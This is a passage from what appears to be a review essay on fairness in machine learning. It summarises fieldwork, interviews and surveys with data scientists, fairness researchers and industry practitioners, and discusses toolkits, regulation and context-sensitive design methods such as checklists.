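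The follow-up supports this reading. When Zhang and colleagues showed models one pair of solved examples from the cultural appropriation benchmark, the three most recent models answered 80–87% of all questions correctly, up from 68–73%. Two examples can show a model what the test's designers want without teaching it much about Lakota or Turkish culture.

The benchmarks also reduce context to a few recorded facts. In the affirmative action questions, the correct answer is to make extra effort for a group if its share of a job is less than three quarters of its share of the workforce and the job pays more than 1.25 times the median wage. When the correct answer is no extra effort, the job pays less than 0.85 times the median. A model could therefore tell the two kinds of question apart by pay alone, without any information about discrimination.

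Critics who think people produce context as they interact would not accept a longer list of facts as context either. Whether a guest should wear a war bonnet may depend on who gave it to him and what the other guests think, but a multiple-choice question provides no way to ask. Some products do let users supply missing context. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so "o bir doktor" can mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor". Google Translate has offered both versions and let the user choose.

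## Fieldwork with data scientists and fairness researchers

Critics tend to judge practitioners by what they publish, but a formula or a benchmark shows little of the thinking behind it. Someone who writes a multiple-choice question about a war bonnet, for example, has to leave out most of the situation but may still have thought about it. To find out what data scientists notice about context and what they do about it, researchers have to watch them work or question them at length. A handful of studies have done so, mostly at universities.

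### Data teams at work

Neff and colleagues drew on two long periods of fieldwork. Anissa Tanweer and Brittany Fiore-Gartland spent more than two years as employees of one of the largest academic data science initiatives in the United States, and their team conducted 100 interviews and wrote about 2,450 pages of notes. Gina Neff and Laura Osburn were part of a team that studied energy modellers, engineers who predict how much energy a planned building will use. That team spent more than 313 hours observing three modellers, who worked on 18 building projects.

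One group at the data science initiative wanted to show that a transit agency could use its electronic payment records for planning. The group was most interested in whether different communities got equal service. But the records covered only riders who tapped a prepaid card, and the researchers realised that people on low incomes might be more likely to pay cash.

To take an invented example, suppose riders make 10,000 trips a week from each of two districts and pay cash for 40% of trips in the poorer district and 10% in the richer one. The card records would include 6,000 trips from the poorer district and 9,000 from the richer one, so a planner who relied on them might give the richer district 50% more buses.

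The group could not correct the error because it did not know how card users differed from the rest of the city. One member described the aim as "making the data less terrible" by telling agencies who was missing. The data scientists were themselves looking for the kind of problem that boyd and Crawford had warned about with Twitter users.

In another case, an oceanographer called Rachel found an abrupt jump in her results from a data set that combined dozens of research cruises. Nothing in the data explained it. She tracked down a researcher from the cruise responsible, who told her that an instrument had been on a different sensitivity setting. Nobody had recorded the change because it hadn't seemed relevant before anyone thought of combining data from different cruises. Rachel adjusted the measurements and then worked with the instrument staff so that later cruises would record such changes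 automatically.

Rachel's case is compatible with both views in the dispute about what context is. The instrument setting became relevant only through a new activity, as Dourish's interactional view predicts, and she learned of it by talking to someone. Once she knew about it, it fitted into a time-stamped column, as an engineer with the representational view would hope. But an instrument setting is much easier to write down than the meaning of a racial category.

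The most deliberate group was building a route planner for wheelchair users on OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers edit. The map treated sidewalks as attributes of streets, so an algorithm could not plot a route along a sidewalk. To propose a new standard, the team interviewed people who used mobility devices and read hundreds of pages of old discussions among the map's editors. Some wheelchair users cared a lot about dropped curbs and others did not. The team also realised it had overlooked people with impaired vision. A couple of its members resented spending so much time "just talking" and wanted to start writing code.

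Neff and colleagues reported seeing little sign of the unreflective data scientist described in some critical writing. Their cases are good evidence against the claim that data scientists in general can't see context, but we can't infer much from them about how many do, because Neff and colleagues wanted examples of good practice and admit that the map team may not have been typical. The teams also had a lot of autonomy, and most of the academic work had little to do with making a profit.

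### Ethics under another name

*Engaging the Ethics of Data Science in Practice* (Barocas and boyd, 2017), an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, draws a similar conclusion from interviews with data scientists. A data scientist who asks whether her records cover the whole population, or what error rate she could defend, is making an ethical decision, but she is likely to think of it as doing her job well. When Barocas and boyd asked about "ethics" directly, many interviewees replied that "this is not my area".

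One interviewee had to decide whether to include people's gender in his data. Including it would let him check the model for gender bias, but then he couldn't say that gender had played no part in it. General advice to be fair would not have resolved this dilemma.

The interviewees often sympathised with the critics' concerns, but they complained that critics misunderstood the techniques, ignored the care that data scientists already took and gave advice too vague to act on. One man said he did not reply to critics because, unlike social scientists, he had not learned to debate. His colleagues also would not have seen a public reply as productive work.

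Barocas and boyd saw a repeat of a 1990s argument in which STS scholars blamed the failures of expert systems on developers who understood too little about the social settings where their software was used. Mark Ackerman replied at the end of that decade that the developers did care. He thought the difficulty was that people know far more about what a system should support socially than about how to build it.

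The article does not say how many people Barocas and boyd interviewed or how they chose them. Their argument also depends partly on counting careful statistical work as ethics. That is reasonable for error rates, since errors affect people, but a data scientist can validate a model carefully without asking whether anyone should use it. Barocas and boyd concede that data scientists may be unprepared for the full range of ethical questions, and that the informal networks they turn to for advice are not good enough.

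### How a sales goal became a credit score

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) shows how a careful team can miss a question of fairness. For the study, one of the two researchers worked as a data scientist at a large US e-commerce and media company from June to November 2017. The fieldwork produced more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes.

A subsidiary with the pseudonym CarCorp collected the details of people who wanted to finance a car but had poor or short credit histories. It sold these "leads" to car dealers. A project manager wanted data scientists to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them, which meant someone had to define quality.

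The staff first agreed that a good lead was someone a dealer could finance. Dealers had different approval rules, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to lend. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, because they had little to gain from it. CarCorp had approximate credit scores for about 10% of its leads, and market research suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved the chance of approval. The task then became predicting who had a score above 500.

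Even this proved too hard. The scores came in ranges, and one common range, 476–525, included scores on both sides of the threshold. The best models did little better than chance. Free tax data by postal area did not help, and the data scientists decided not to buy commercial credit data that they could not test first. The company halted the project two months later.

The two versions of the task would have treated applicants differently. Suppose 400 of 1,000 applicants have scores below 500, and 40 of those could get a loan from at least one dealer. A perfect threshold model would screen out all 40, whereas a matching model could have found them a loan. But a matching model would also reproduce the dealers' prejudices. If a dealer had always refused people from one neighbourhood, the model would stop sending that dealer applicants from there, while the threshold model would still send everyone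 above 500. Passi and Barocas do not think it is obvious which version is fairer.

Passi and Barocas report that CarCorp's staff did not explicitly debate the system's ethical implications, and that the available data, the cost and the needs of the business shaped the task far more than anyone's moral views. An engineer who ran a fairness toolkit on the finished model would have compared error rates in predicting scores above 500, and would have had no reason to learn that the company had started with a different target.

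The staff were aware of context, however. Ron, a business analyst, thought the project had failed because people have bad credit for thousands of reasons, such as gambling, divorce or an unstable income in the past, and the data could not capture most of them. A critic could have made the same point, but Ron was explaining why the model predicted badly and did not ask whether the company should sort people this way.

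Sometimes the formulation of a problem makes the ethical issue plain. Passi and Barocas describe how some US colleges predict how large a discount will persuade each applicant to enrol. A college that charges $20,000 a year can give one poor student a full scholarship or offer $5,000 each to four richer students who would otherwise go elsewhere. The four would together pay $60,000 a year, or $240,000 over four years. Anyone who sees this calculation can object to it. At CarCorp, the target changed in small, sensible steps, so there was no comparable moment to object.

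Data miners have known since the 1990s that this stage matters. CRISP-DM, their most widely adopted project guide, begins with "business understanding", in which analysts convert an organisation's aims into a data-mining problem. Analysts following it are also expected to move back and forth between stages. The guide contains very little detail on how to do the conversion, and adding a record of each rejected target and the reason for rejecting it would take little effort. CarCorp is only one case. Passi and Barocas chose it because the changes of target were easy to see, but they saw similar changes in other projects at the company.

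### Asking data scientists to analyse their critics

Neff and colleagues recommend that critics and data scientists work together more. Moats and Seaver (2019) describe an attempt at this in *You Social Scientists Love Mind Games*. They asked practising data scientists to analyse a collection of critical social science about data science, using co-word analysis, which finds words that tend to occur together, and topic modelling, which sorts the vocabulary into themes. They wanted to start a discussion about the texts and about what such an analysis would miss.

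A standard topic model ignores word order, so it treats "fairness is a property of models, not of social systems" and "fairness is a property of social systems, not of models" as identical. The sentences use the same words but make opposite claims, and Selbst and colleagues defend the second against the first.

The exercise produced more friction than analysis. Moats and Seaver attribute the general difficulty to unexamined assumptions on both sides about how data science and its critics should relate. A reading group of data scientists and other researchers suggested a simpler explanation, summarized in Day (2022). The participants seemed to have no way to succeed, because data scientists use quantitative methods to answer specific questions and the task did not include one. Some in the group thought the data scientists should have been asked to read and discuss the papers instead. Others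 replied that the exercise was an early pilot and had value if it started a conversation.

This helps explain the remark in the title. Someone who expects a task to come with a question and a test of success may suspect a trick when it has neither. A social scientist who wants to provoke reflection may find that suspicion more interesting than any result. Both reactions are reasonable, but the organisers bear more of the responsibility because they took a method out of the kind of work where it is useful, much as critics complain is done with data.

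Similar tools worked well for researchers who had a definite question. In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) studied what the main conference on fairness, accountability and transparency published between 2018 and 2021. They combined topic modelling and citation analysis with reading and classifying papers by hand, and found that machine learning and quantitative work on fairness had crowded out discussion of policy and governance. People inside the field had reached one of the critics' conclusions, partly by using engineers' methods. One of the five researchers, Jon Kleinberg, had helped to prove that fairness measures conflict.

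### What makes fairness research doable

The critique is aimed most directly at the people who invent fairness methods. For *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024), Fahimi, Russo and colleagues interviewed ten senior computer scientists in Europe who worked on fairness. The interviews, held in 2022, lasted 60 to 90 minutes.

Fahimi and colleagues borrowed an idea from Joan Fujimura's study of cancer laboratories. Fujimura argued that a scientific problem is "doable" only if the experiment, the laboratory and the wider world of funders, partners and colleagues fit together. Making them fit takes "articulation work", such as planning, hiring and writing proposals. Fahimi and colleagues suspected that fair ML researchers kept to technical methods partly because socially oriented research required too much of this work.

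Fairness was once hard to turn into a doable research problem. Early contributors recalled that, before about 2015, most computer scientists cared about problems such as efficiency and did not see why fairness mattered. One man who searched the internet for "fair analytics" found only a job fair. A biased data set helped persuade colleagues because a researcher could train a classifier on it and show them the discrimination. Fairness measures and toolkits later made results easy to compare and pass on to companies. The portability that critics distrust therefore helped make fairness a respectable subject in computer science.

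The interviewees' working conditions also favoured technical research. Projects typically lasted three to five years, and time often ran out before anyone had tested the software with real users. Professors had to find work for the staff they already employed, whose skills were in computer science. They also had to publish, and to keep up with a literature too large for anyone to read in full.

Companies supplied data and money, and limited what researchers could do with them. One professor was developing a fair credit-scoring model with a bank and considered building separate models to predict default within six months, within a year and so on, but the bank could not afford to maintain them all. Another worked with an insurer that wanted to prepare for future regulation and perhaps influence it, though it did not necessarily consider its existing models unfair.

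This explanation is more useful than the charge that computer scientists don't care, because it suggests what to change. A funder could pay for a user study from the start and give social scientists a larger role, as Fahimi and colleagues propose. But the interviews don't establish that researchers would do more social research if they had the time. People readily blame their circumstances for not doing work they didn't want to do, and some of the ten interviewees had other reasons.

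### Acceptance, translation and rejection

Four of the ten wanted the field to take in more social research. One professor said that researchers should stop treating fairness as just another machine learning problem and return to fundamental questions, such as what it means for a data set to record only two genders. Another had learned that collaborations with social scientists did not happen by themselves and deliberately negotiated for them. In *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), eleven practitioners in data science, engineering, design and governance likewise recommended more reflection and more work across disciplines. Such agreement is easy to express in an interview, and user studies still counted as an extra task for the researchers Fahimi and colleagues interviewed.

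A more common response was to adapt the critics' demands to the laboratory. One professor sent doctoral students to do "short ethnographic studies" at partner organisations. The students had no formal training and spent several days at a site, where ethnographers usually spend months or years. Another researcher wanted to know how users would see an algorithm he was designing, so he asked his colleagues to stand in for the users.

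The short visits may have been worthwhile. In a few days a student could discover that loan officers ignore a score, which would be enough to change a design, though she would be unlikely to learn why they distrust it. The colleagues were a much worse substitute, because people who build algorithms are likely to differ from the intended users in the ways that matter. Translation can also strip an idea of most of its meaning. An interviewee in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) defined fairness as "when data is accurate", which would make the hospital algorithm fair, because its cost data were accurate. But replacing cost with illness as the label was also a translation, and it successfully repaired that algorithm.

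Outright rejection was rarer. A Belgian professor and early contributor to the field held that computer scientists should correct distortions in data and ask computational and statistical questions, not "political ones". He has a point, because nobody elected computer scientists to decide what a just society looks like. But the two kinds of question can't be fully separated. To decide whether arrests or medical costs give a distorted picture, a researcher needs a view of what the data ought to measure, and that view can't come from the data.

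The data scientists who spoke to Barocas and boyd had a narrower objection. They often shared the critics' worries but found the advice impractical. This is the objection critics can do most about, by saying what a team should do differently on a particular project. It also doesn't show that the critics' diagnosis is wrong, since a problem can be real even if nobody has a workable remedy.

### How far the samples reach

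These studies describe how people responded, but not how common each response is. Fahimi and colleagues listed twenty people from the directory of an EU-funded project on fair AI. Eleven agreed to take part and ten did. Most of the ten were collaborators in the project, which may have made them more open to social research than other computer scientists. Even in a random sample, a finding of four out of ten would be compatible with anything from about 12% to 74% of the field.

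A larger survey by Laufer and colleagues had a similar weakness. They emailed 918 authors, reviewers and organisers of the fairness conference, and 60 replied. Of the 54 who described their politics, two thirds chose "liberal" and none chose "conservative" or "libertarian". Even if 40 of the 60 had made the same criticism of the field, the true share among all 918 could be anywhere from 4% to 98%, because 858 people did not reply.

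Because interviews record how people explain their work afterwards, Fahimi and colleagues recommend observing laboratories directly. But a team may think harder about who is missing from its data when an ethnographer is present.

None of the studies compared the systems that reflective and unreflective teams built, so they can't show that reflection makes a system fairer. A comparison would need to follow several teams with similar tasks until people were using the results. University researchers can change their question when the data turn out to be unsuitable, but employees with a sales target often can't. The studies describe only one corporate data science project in detail, CarCorp's, and its staff did not explicitly debate the ethics of their system. One case can't show whether commercial pressure was the reason.

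## Interviews and surveys of practitioners in industry

CarCorp was only one company, but researchers have questioned thousands of people at other firms about how they handle fairness and what gets in their way. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 such studies from 2019 to August 2025, which cover explainability, privacy and safety as well as fairness. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computing and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new.

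Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Surveys were used in 28 and workshops in 26, sometimes alongside interviews. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher questions people while watching them work, and two ran controlled experiments. Most of the evidence therefore consists of employees' accounts of their own work. Researchers can learn from interviews why someone skipped a fairness test, but interviews are a poor way to measure how often this happens.

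### The early picture

Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten large companies. The teams worked on products such as web search, chatbots and image captions. The researchers then surveyed 267 people in the industry.

Teams mostly reacted to complaints. One software engineer said that you put the model out and learn of fairness problems "if someone raises hell online". In the survey, 21% of respondents said their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority, and 36% said it gave none at all. The survey asked only 26% of respondents, about 69 people, about fairness metrics, and 23% of those, about 16 people, said their team clearly had some. Some of the respondents who weren't asked may have had metrics too.

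Fair ML researchers had mostly taken a data set as given and looked for ways to correct the model. Product teams more often changed the data. Among respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73% said they had collected more data. This works only if someone knows what to collect. A developer whose image-captioning system misidentified celebrities from some countries could have recognised Beyoncé in a picture, but not a star from Taiwan.

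Several interviewees had reached some of the critics' conclusions on their own. A manager of teaching software said the team looked at how the whole product affected different groups of students, much as doctors test a drug, instead of checking individual models for fairness. Another team's image captioner kept labelling female doctors as nurses, so the team replaced both labels with "healthcare professional". This made the captions vaguer but removed the error without changing the model. A search team tried to vary the pictures for "CEO", which were mostly of white men, and learned that many users thought it unethical for a company to manipulate results.

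The practitioners interviewed asked mostly for practical aids: metrics, checklists and case studies suited to their own products. They seldom asked whether a product should exist, but the interviewers had taken them through the stages of building one, which left little occasion to raise that question.

The sample probably makes the industry look better than it is. Holstein and colleagues approached teams whose products had attracted bad press and asked them to pass the invitation on. Many people declined because they feared exposure, so those who took part may have cared about fairness more than most. The survey's list of needs is also less informative than it looks, because it is easy to endorse a tool that someone else will build. Respondents rated more than a dozen kinds of support, and between 52% and 71% of those asked called each one very or extremely useful.

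### What changed after 2022

About a third of the studies in the review by Deng and colleagues appeared by the end of 2022 and two thirds after that. The two periods differ in several ways:

| | Studies from 2019 to 2022 | Studies since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Many developers saw no connection between fairness and their work | Even people outside specialist roles could explain why it mattered |
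| Roles | Individual advocates, often without formal support | Specialist engineers, designers and policy analysts, and oversight boards at some firms |
| Fairness testing | None, or improvised, often after a public complaint | Established procedures in many of the teams studied |
| Toolkits | Little known, and often introduced by the researchers | In regular use at some firms, which adapt them to their own needs |

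Some teams in the recent studies look for bias while they are still defining the problem, which CarCorp's staff did not do in 2017. Some companies also count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets.

It is hard to say how much of this is real change, because the later studies questioned different people. Some recruited fairness specialists, a profession that hardly existed in 2019. Suppose 10% of ordinary developers and 80% of specialists test for fairness. If one participant in ten is a specialist, a study would find that 17% test for fairness. If half are specialists, it would find 45%, even if nobody had changed what they did. The same problem affects Marie Oldfield's 2024 survey, in which more respondents considered fairness important than in the survey by Holstein and colleagues. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the samples and questions differed.

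Repeat interviews with the same people avoid this problem. *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology* (Vaast, 2025) drew on 55 interviews with AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023. According to Deng and colleagues, the second round included 26 people from the first. Whether or not they had much experience of responsible AI work, they thought that the industry had come to treat AI ethics as more important.

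This is the best evidence of change over time, because the same developers were interviewed in both rounds. But they were describing a general mood, and they were also three years further into their careers. ChatGPT had come out between the two rounds and put the risks of AI in the news every day. Developers who are aware of the risks may also still not know what to do. Vaast was studying moral ambivalence, which arises when a developer can see reasonable arguments for opposite courses of action.

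### Running every metric in the toolkit

Wider use of fairness toolkits helps only if people understand the results. In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) studied how toolkits affect developers' practices. Deng and colleagues report that many participants applied every metric a toolkit offered without knowing what each one meant or whether it suited the case, and then tried to use the metrics they had picked to justify the model as fair.

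The first version of Amsterdam's welfare model shows why this is risky. It treated non-Dutch applicants worse by three common measures and Dutch applicants worse by the fourth, the false discovery rate. A developer who computed all four and did not understand them could have cited the fourth as proof that the model was not biased against foreigners. Running many metrics also produces false alarms. If a fair model has a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent tests, it has a 40% chance of failing at least one. (Real fairness metrics overlap, so the true figure would be lower.)

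*Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) describes another mistake, made while people in industry thought aloud as they used the software. Some participants tried to remove bias by deleting the column for sex. Deleting a column would not have helped in Amsterdam, where the first model was biased by nationality without using it. Deleting a column from the whole data set also removes the information needed to check for such bias.

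These observations are stronger evidence than most of the interviews, because the researchers did not have to rely on participants' memories. However, people trying an unfamiliar tool in front of a researcher may make more mistakes than they would after a month's practice. Still, in interviews from 2021 to 2025, researchers repeatedly found the same confusion among people who wanted to use toolkits. Many could not distinguish disparate impact, which compares the share of each group that a model selects, from equal opportunity, which compares true positive rates. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that practitioners, including some whose job was responsible AI, lacked the expertise or training they needed.

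A better explanation next to each metric would reduce the confusion, but it would not stop a developer who wants the model to pass from choosing a metric that it passes. To prevent that, a team would have to choose its metric and give its reasons before seeing the results, as Amsterdam's officials did.

### Guidance that fits nobody's product

More than 100 papers in the review report that tools and guidance are too abstract for the work people do. The complaint is as common in recent studies as in early ones. In 2024 Jacques Bughin surveyed more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe and found that companies struggled to apply published guidelines because these did not correspond to particular stages of development.

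The missing detail differs by product. A lender has to work with a legal definition of discrimination and limits on collecting data about race. A team building a chatbot needs to judge whole conversations, including their tone, but the standard toolkits assess one classification at a time. Most toolkits also examine a finished model's predictions and offer little help with labelling data or choosing features, where much of the bias may enter.

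Methods designed for every setting often give practitioners too little guidance to act on, which is how users experience the portability trap that Selbst and colleagues described. Madaio, Chen and colleagues make a similar point in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* about general-purpose checklists, which can lose the relevance and detail that people need to use them. In their study of how practitioners adapt one such checklist, data scientists and product managers rewrote its items and built them into the tools they already used.

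Adapting a checklist is sensible, but a team that can rewrite it can also delete questions it doesn't want to answer. Teams with different versions also can't easily compare results. Only 19 of the 161 studies proposed a tool for a particular application, field or stage of development, and many of these tools were designed with practitioners.

Sometimes a team has a suitable measure but no data on who belongs to which group. Companies that make software for American schools are often not allowed to collect pupils' race or gender. They can look up a school's overall demographics, but a data scientist or researcher on one such product told Holstein and colleagues that only the gifted pupils might be using it. If a school is 30% Black but its gifted class of 100 is 10% Black, a team that relied on the school's figures would expect 30 Black users when there were only 10.

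One hiring company tried to estimate the demographic data it lacked. Its data scientists built a "SETHtimator", which estimated sex and ethnicity from people's names and internet addresses, but decided it was too unreliable to use. They would have had to audit the estimator itself before using it to audit other systems. Encryption can restrict demographic data to audits, but interviewees thought that persuading schools, patients or regulators to trust it would be much of the difficulty. Critics who ask for richer information about people's circumstances face the same obstacle, since some of those people have good reasons to withhold it.

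### Time, money and the launch date

Practitioners' most common complaint, reported in more than 120 papers, is that their employers give responsible AI work too little support compared with building and releasing products. Deng and colleagues counted papers that mention this problem, and interviewers usually ask about problems, so the count does not show that three quarters of companies do this. But many research groups reported the problem over six years, and the details are consistent.

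For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people who worked on AI ethics. The longer paper, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), describes three barriers. Companies organise work around product launches, so an ethics review that delays one is unwelcome. They reward measurable results, and ethics is hard to measure. They also reorganise teams so often that an employee who has won a manager's trust may soon have to start again with another. Raising concerns was a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds.

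Many participants in other studies had to work within schedules and budgets set by product teams. They described testing a model superficially because they lacked time for more. The constraints were more severe at start-ups than at large companies, since start-ups were short of money and had no specialist staff. Some practitioners said colleagues avoided responsible AI work for these reasons, and others reported burnout.

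Numbers can help employees with little authority raise a concern, because they can show a manager an error rate and ask what the company will do about it. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024), which draws on interviews with 75 researchers, developers, activists and others, argues that some forms of AI ethics work have gained legitimacy by appealing to automation and quantification. Similarly, the manager of a translation product told Holstein and colleagues that a hundred examples of a fault would make it far easier to convince co-workers that it was serious and get them to fix it. Critics of fairness measures tend to overlook this use of the measures. Relying on numbers may also mean that a harm nobody has counted, such as an insulting search result, gets less attention than a small difference in error rates.

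Specialist jobs have not removed the problem. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) describes ethics teams as having precarious authority and using informal strategies to win support from product teams. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* mentions that Microsoft laid off one of its AI ethics teams and defended the decision by saying it had moved people into product teams. Such a move could bring ethics closer to the engineering or leave nobody with the standing to object to a launch, and counting job titles would not show which had happened.

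The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) summarises recent interviews with engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. The engineers could readily name risks and the safeguards they wanted, but often lacked the authority or incentives to act. The researchers call this "ethical awareness without ethical agency". It fits the larger pattern of rising awareness and continuing complaints about employers.

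Employees have an obvious reason to blame their employer, just as Fahimi's professors had to blame their funding, but two findings make the explanation more believable in the employees' case. Holstein and colleagues found people working on fairness in their own time, which they would be unlikely to do if they were indifferent to it. And in a 2022 survey by Maurice Jakesch and co-authors, AI practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of performance, whereas the general public leaned towards safety and privacy. It is easy to claim to value fairness in a survey, but these answers don't support the idea that practitioners care less about it than other people do.

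### Whom the studies reached, and who ran them

Only nine of the 161 papers included participants from Asia, which affects what counts as awareness. Deng and colleagues cite a comparison by Di Di, in which US technology workers worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while Chinese workers hoped it would narrow the income gap between regions. The review treats the Chinese answers as a sign of low awareness, but they could equally reflect a different view of which inequality matters most. If critics are right that fairness depends on its social setting, a questionnaire built around American categories is a poor test of whether Chinese workers have thought about fairness.

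Many of the researchers are also close to the companies. Five of the nine people who wrote the review work at Microsoft Research, as did four of the five who wrote the 2018 study. All nine have written papers that met the review's criteria. About a fifth of the 161 papers have at least one industry author. Such researchers can reach people who would not respond to an outsider, and Holstein's contacts said they distrusted academics who criticised companies from outside. But employees may be careful about what they tell a colleague, and researchers about what they publish.

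One of the review's main findings is weak support from employers, so it does not read like a defence of the industry. A bias towards tools seems more likely, because researchers who design toolkits and checklists have more reason to conclude that practitioners need better ones than that a company should drop a product.

The studies also provide little evidence about the most powerful current systems. Most concern models that predict or classify, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. When a firm builds a product on another company's language model, the firm may not know how the model was trained and the developer may not know the product's users, so neither can easily audit the whole system alone. Jennifer Cobbe and co-authors use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a firm can't see.

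### The effect of regulation

Practitioners often say that they get time and staff for responsible AI work because of the law. An engineer who asks for three weeks to test a model for bias is asking for a favour, but the company's lawyers will probably support her if it could face a fine. The clearest sign of this is that privacy came first in all four surveys in the review that compared how practitioners ranked different concerns, while the rankings of fairness and transparency varied. Privacy also has the most established law behind it, notably the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and European practitioners often said that they first encountered responsible AI through that regulation.

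Several studies found that companies also act before a law applies, writing policies and creating roles because they expect rules such as the EU's AI Act. Practitioners in *Beyond the Algorithm* wanted standards of this kind because their employers tended to relax their voluntary principles as deadlines approached. Ali and colleagues argue that regulation could also protect employees who raise concerns.

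Legal pressure does not guarantee that organisations test for fairness well. Studies of finance, recruitment and health care, where laws on privacy and discrimination already applied, found that organisations made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the skills to do it. Deng and colleagues compare this with the sociologist Lauren Edelman's research on US employers, who responded to anti-discrimination law by creating offices and procedures. Courts accepted these as evidence of good faith even where little else had changed. The Manchester researchers found a similar pattern in engineers' accounts of tick-box reviews, and call it "compliance theatre".

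If expecting a law is enough to make companies invest, a delay could make them stop. The National Law Review article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit scoring, to December 2027 and August 2028. Many of these duties had been due in August 2026. Companies that have already hired specialists may use the extra time to do the work properly, but those that were waiting until the last moment can now wait longer and may wonder whether the date will move again.

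The United States federal government has gone further, changing its aims as well as its timetable. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, which can make a practice unlawful because of its unequal effects, regardless of intent. In July he told agencies to buy only language models that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Companies that sell to the government may now see a risk in advertising their fairness work, and some teams may continue testing for fairness but call it quality control.

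But employers still have a legal reason to check whether their software selects one group at less than 80% of another's rate. Congress wrote the disparate-impact rule for employment into statute in 1991, so rejected applicants can still sue. Firms that sell in Europe also have to prepare for the new dates.

How companies have responded is unknown. The studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed stop in August 2025, and researchers did many of the interviews well before then. It would be useful to question the developers in Vaast's study again, since their earlier answers are on record. It would be even more useful to learn from inside a few companies how many fairness tests they ran each year and how often a bad result delayed a launch.

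## Tools and methods designed to take account of context

Practitioners complain that most responsible AI tools are too general for their products, and critics of fair ML distrust the tools for much the same reason. Several groups of researchers have therefore designed methods that make a team examine the setting before, or instead of, computing a fairness measure.

### Three dilemmas and a hiring screen

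Domínguez Hernández and Galanos, who had worked with AI developers on joint research projects, turned the critique into three dilemmas for a team to discuss. The team has to decide whether to start from the data or the problem, whether to generalise or fit the setting, and whether to trust measurement or question it. An auditor could then examine the reasons the team gave for its choices.

Suppose a retailer with 40 shops wants software to screen job applications. It has records of 2,000 past hires, including the rating a manager gave each one after a year.

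A team that started from the data would predict the ratings, which the retailer already has, while a team that started from the problem would ask what is wrong with the retailer's hiring. If new staff leave because their shifts change at short notice, the retailer needs a better rota and may not need a model. If it overlooks good applicants, its records won't help much, because they contain no ratings for people it turned away. It would have to collect new data, for instance by giving every applicant a short work test. Domínguez Hernández and Galanos give the example of old databases that record only two sexes. Starting from the needs of trans and non-binary people may require paying for a new data set.

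The retailer must also choose between one model for the whole company and one for each shop. Each shop has only about 50 past hires. If 70% of hires get a good rating, chance typically moves a shop's measured rate by 6.5 percentage points, compared with 1 point for the whole company, so a shop's own model would learn a lot of noise. But the company-wide model might give an applicant a lower score for weak English at a shop where most customers speak Bengali. Domínguez Hernández and Galanos accept that a data set which fits only one setting defeats the purpose of modelling. The retailer could use one model and let each shop change the criteria, provided the shop records its reasons.

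The last dilemma is how far to trust the managers' ratings. Someone who trusts measurement would check whether the model predicts the ratings equally well for each group, while someone who questions it would object that a rating partly reflects the manager's tastes. Domínguez Hernández and Galanos see risks in both attitudes. Trust can lead to "computer said so" decisions, and doubt can lead to advice too vague for a team with a deadline to use. The retailer could ask a second manager to rate 100 employees without seeing the original scores. If the two managers disagreed much more about one group than about others, the ratings would be a poor label for that group. Agreement wouldn't rule out bias, because the managers might share a prejudice.

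The dilemmas are useful prompts. At CarCorp, the car-finance company where a search for good leads became a prediction of credit scores, the first dilemma would have given staff a chance to notice the change. But Domínguez Hernández and Galanos report no trial of the dilemmas and offer no rule for settling them. They compare them to koans, the paradoxes that Zen students meditate on.

### A checklist made with practitioners

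Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, began by holding interviews and workshops with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to learn what developers thought they could use. Most existing ethics checklists consisted of yes-or-no questions, and few of their designers had involved practitioners. Other industries had learned that this was risky. Airline pilots had skipped or bundled checklist items they considered redundant, which contributed to crashes in the 1980s, and surgeons at first refused to use their checklists.

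Madaio and colleagues took structural engineering as a better model for their fairness checklist. Engineers use checklists to confirm that the people responsible for a building have met and discussed its risks. The fairness checklist likewise prompts discussion at six stages, from the first idea to changes after launch. Teams look for possible harms to particular groups, define their own fairness criteria and seek the views of people the system will affect. The checklist has no pass mark, but a team that can't remove a harm from its prototype has to explain why and consider abandoning the system. Selbst and colleagues said fair ML researchers tend to overlook the option of abandoning a system.

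Practitioners hoped the checklist would make it easier to raise concerns about fairness. One described having to be the "annoying squeaky wheel" because the development process had no set point for raising them. If discussing fairness were a required step, an employee could raise a problem without seeming to obstruct the launch. Participants expected the most trouble with consulting affected people and monitoring fairness after launch, since their teams lacked the resources or methods.

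Some practitioners also shared the critics' fears. One worried that formal procedures would produce "really procedural understandings of fairness", and another worried that teams would game any numerical target.

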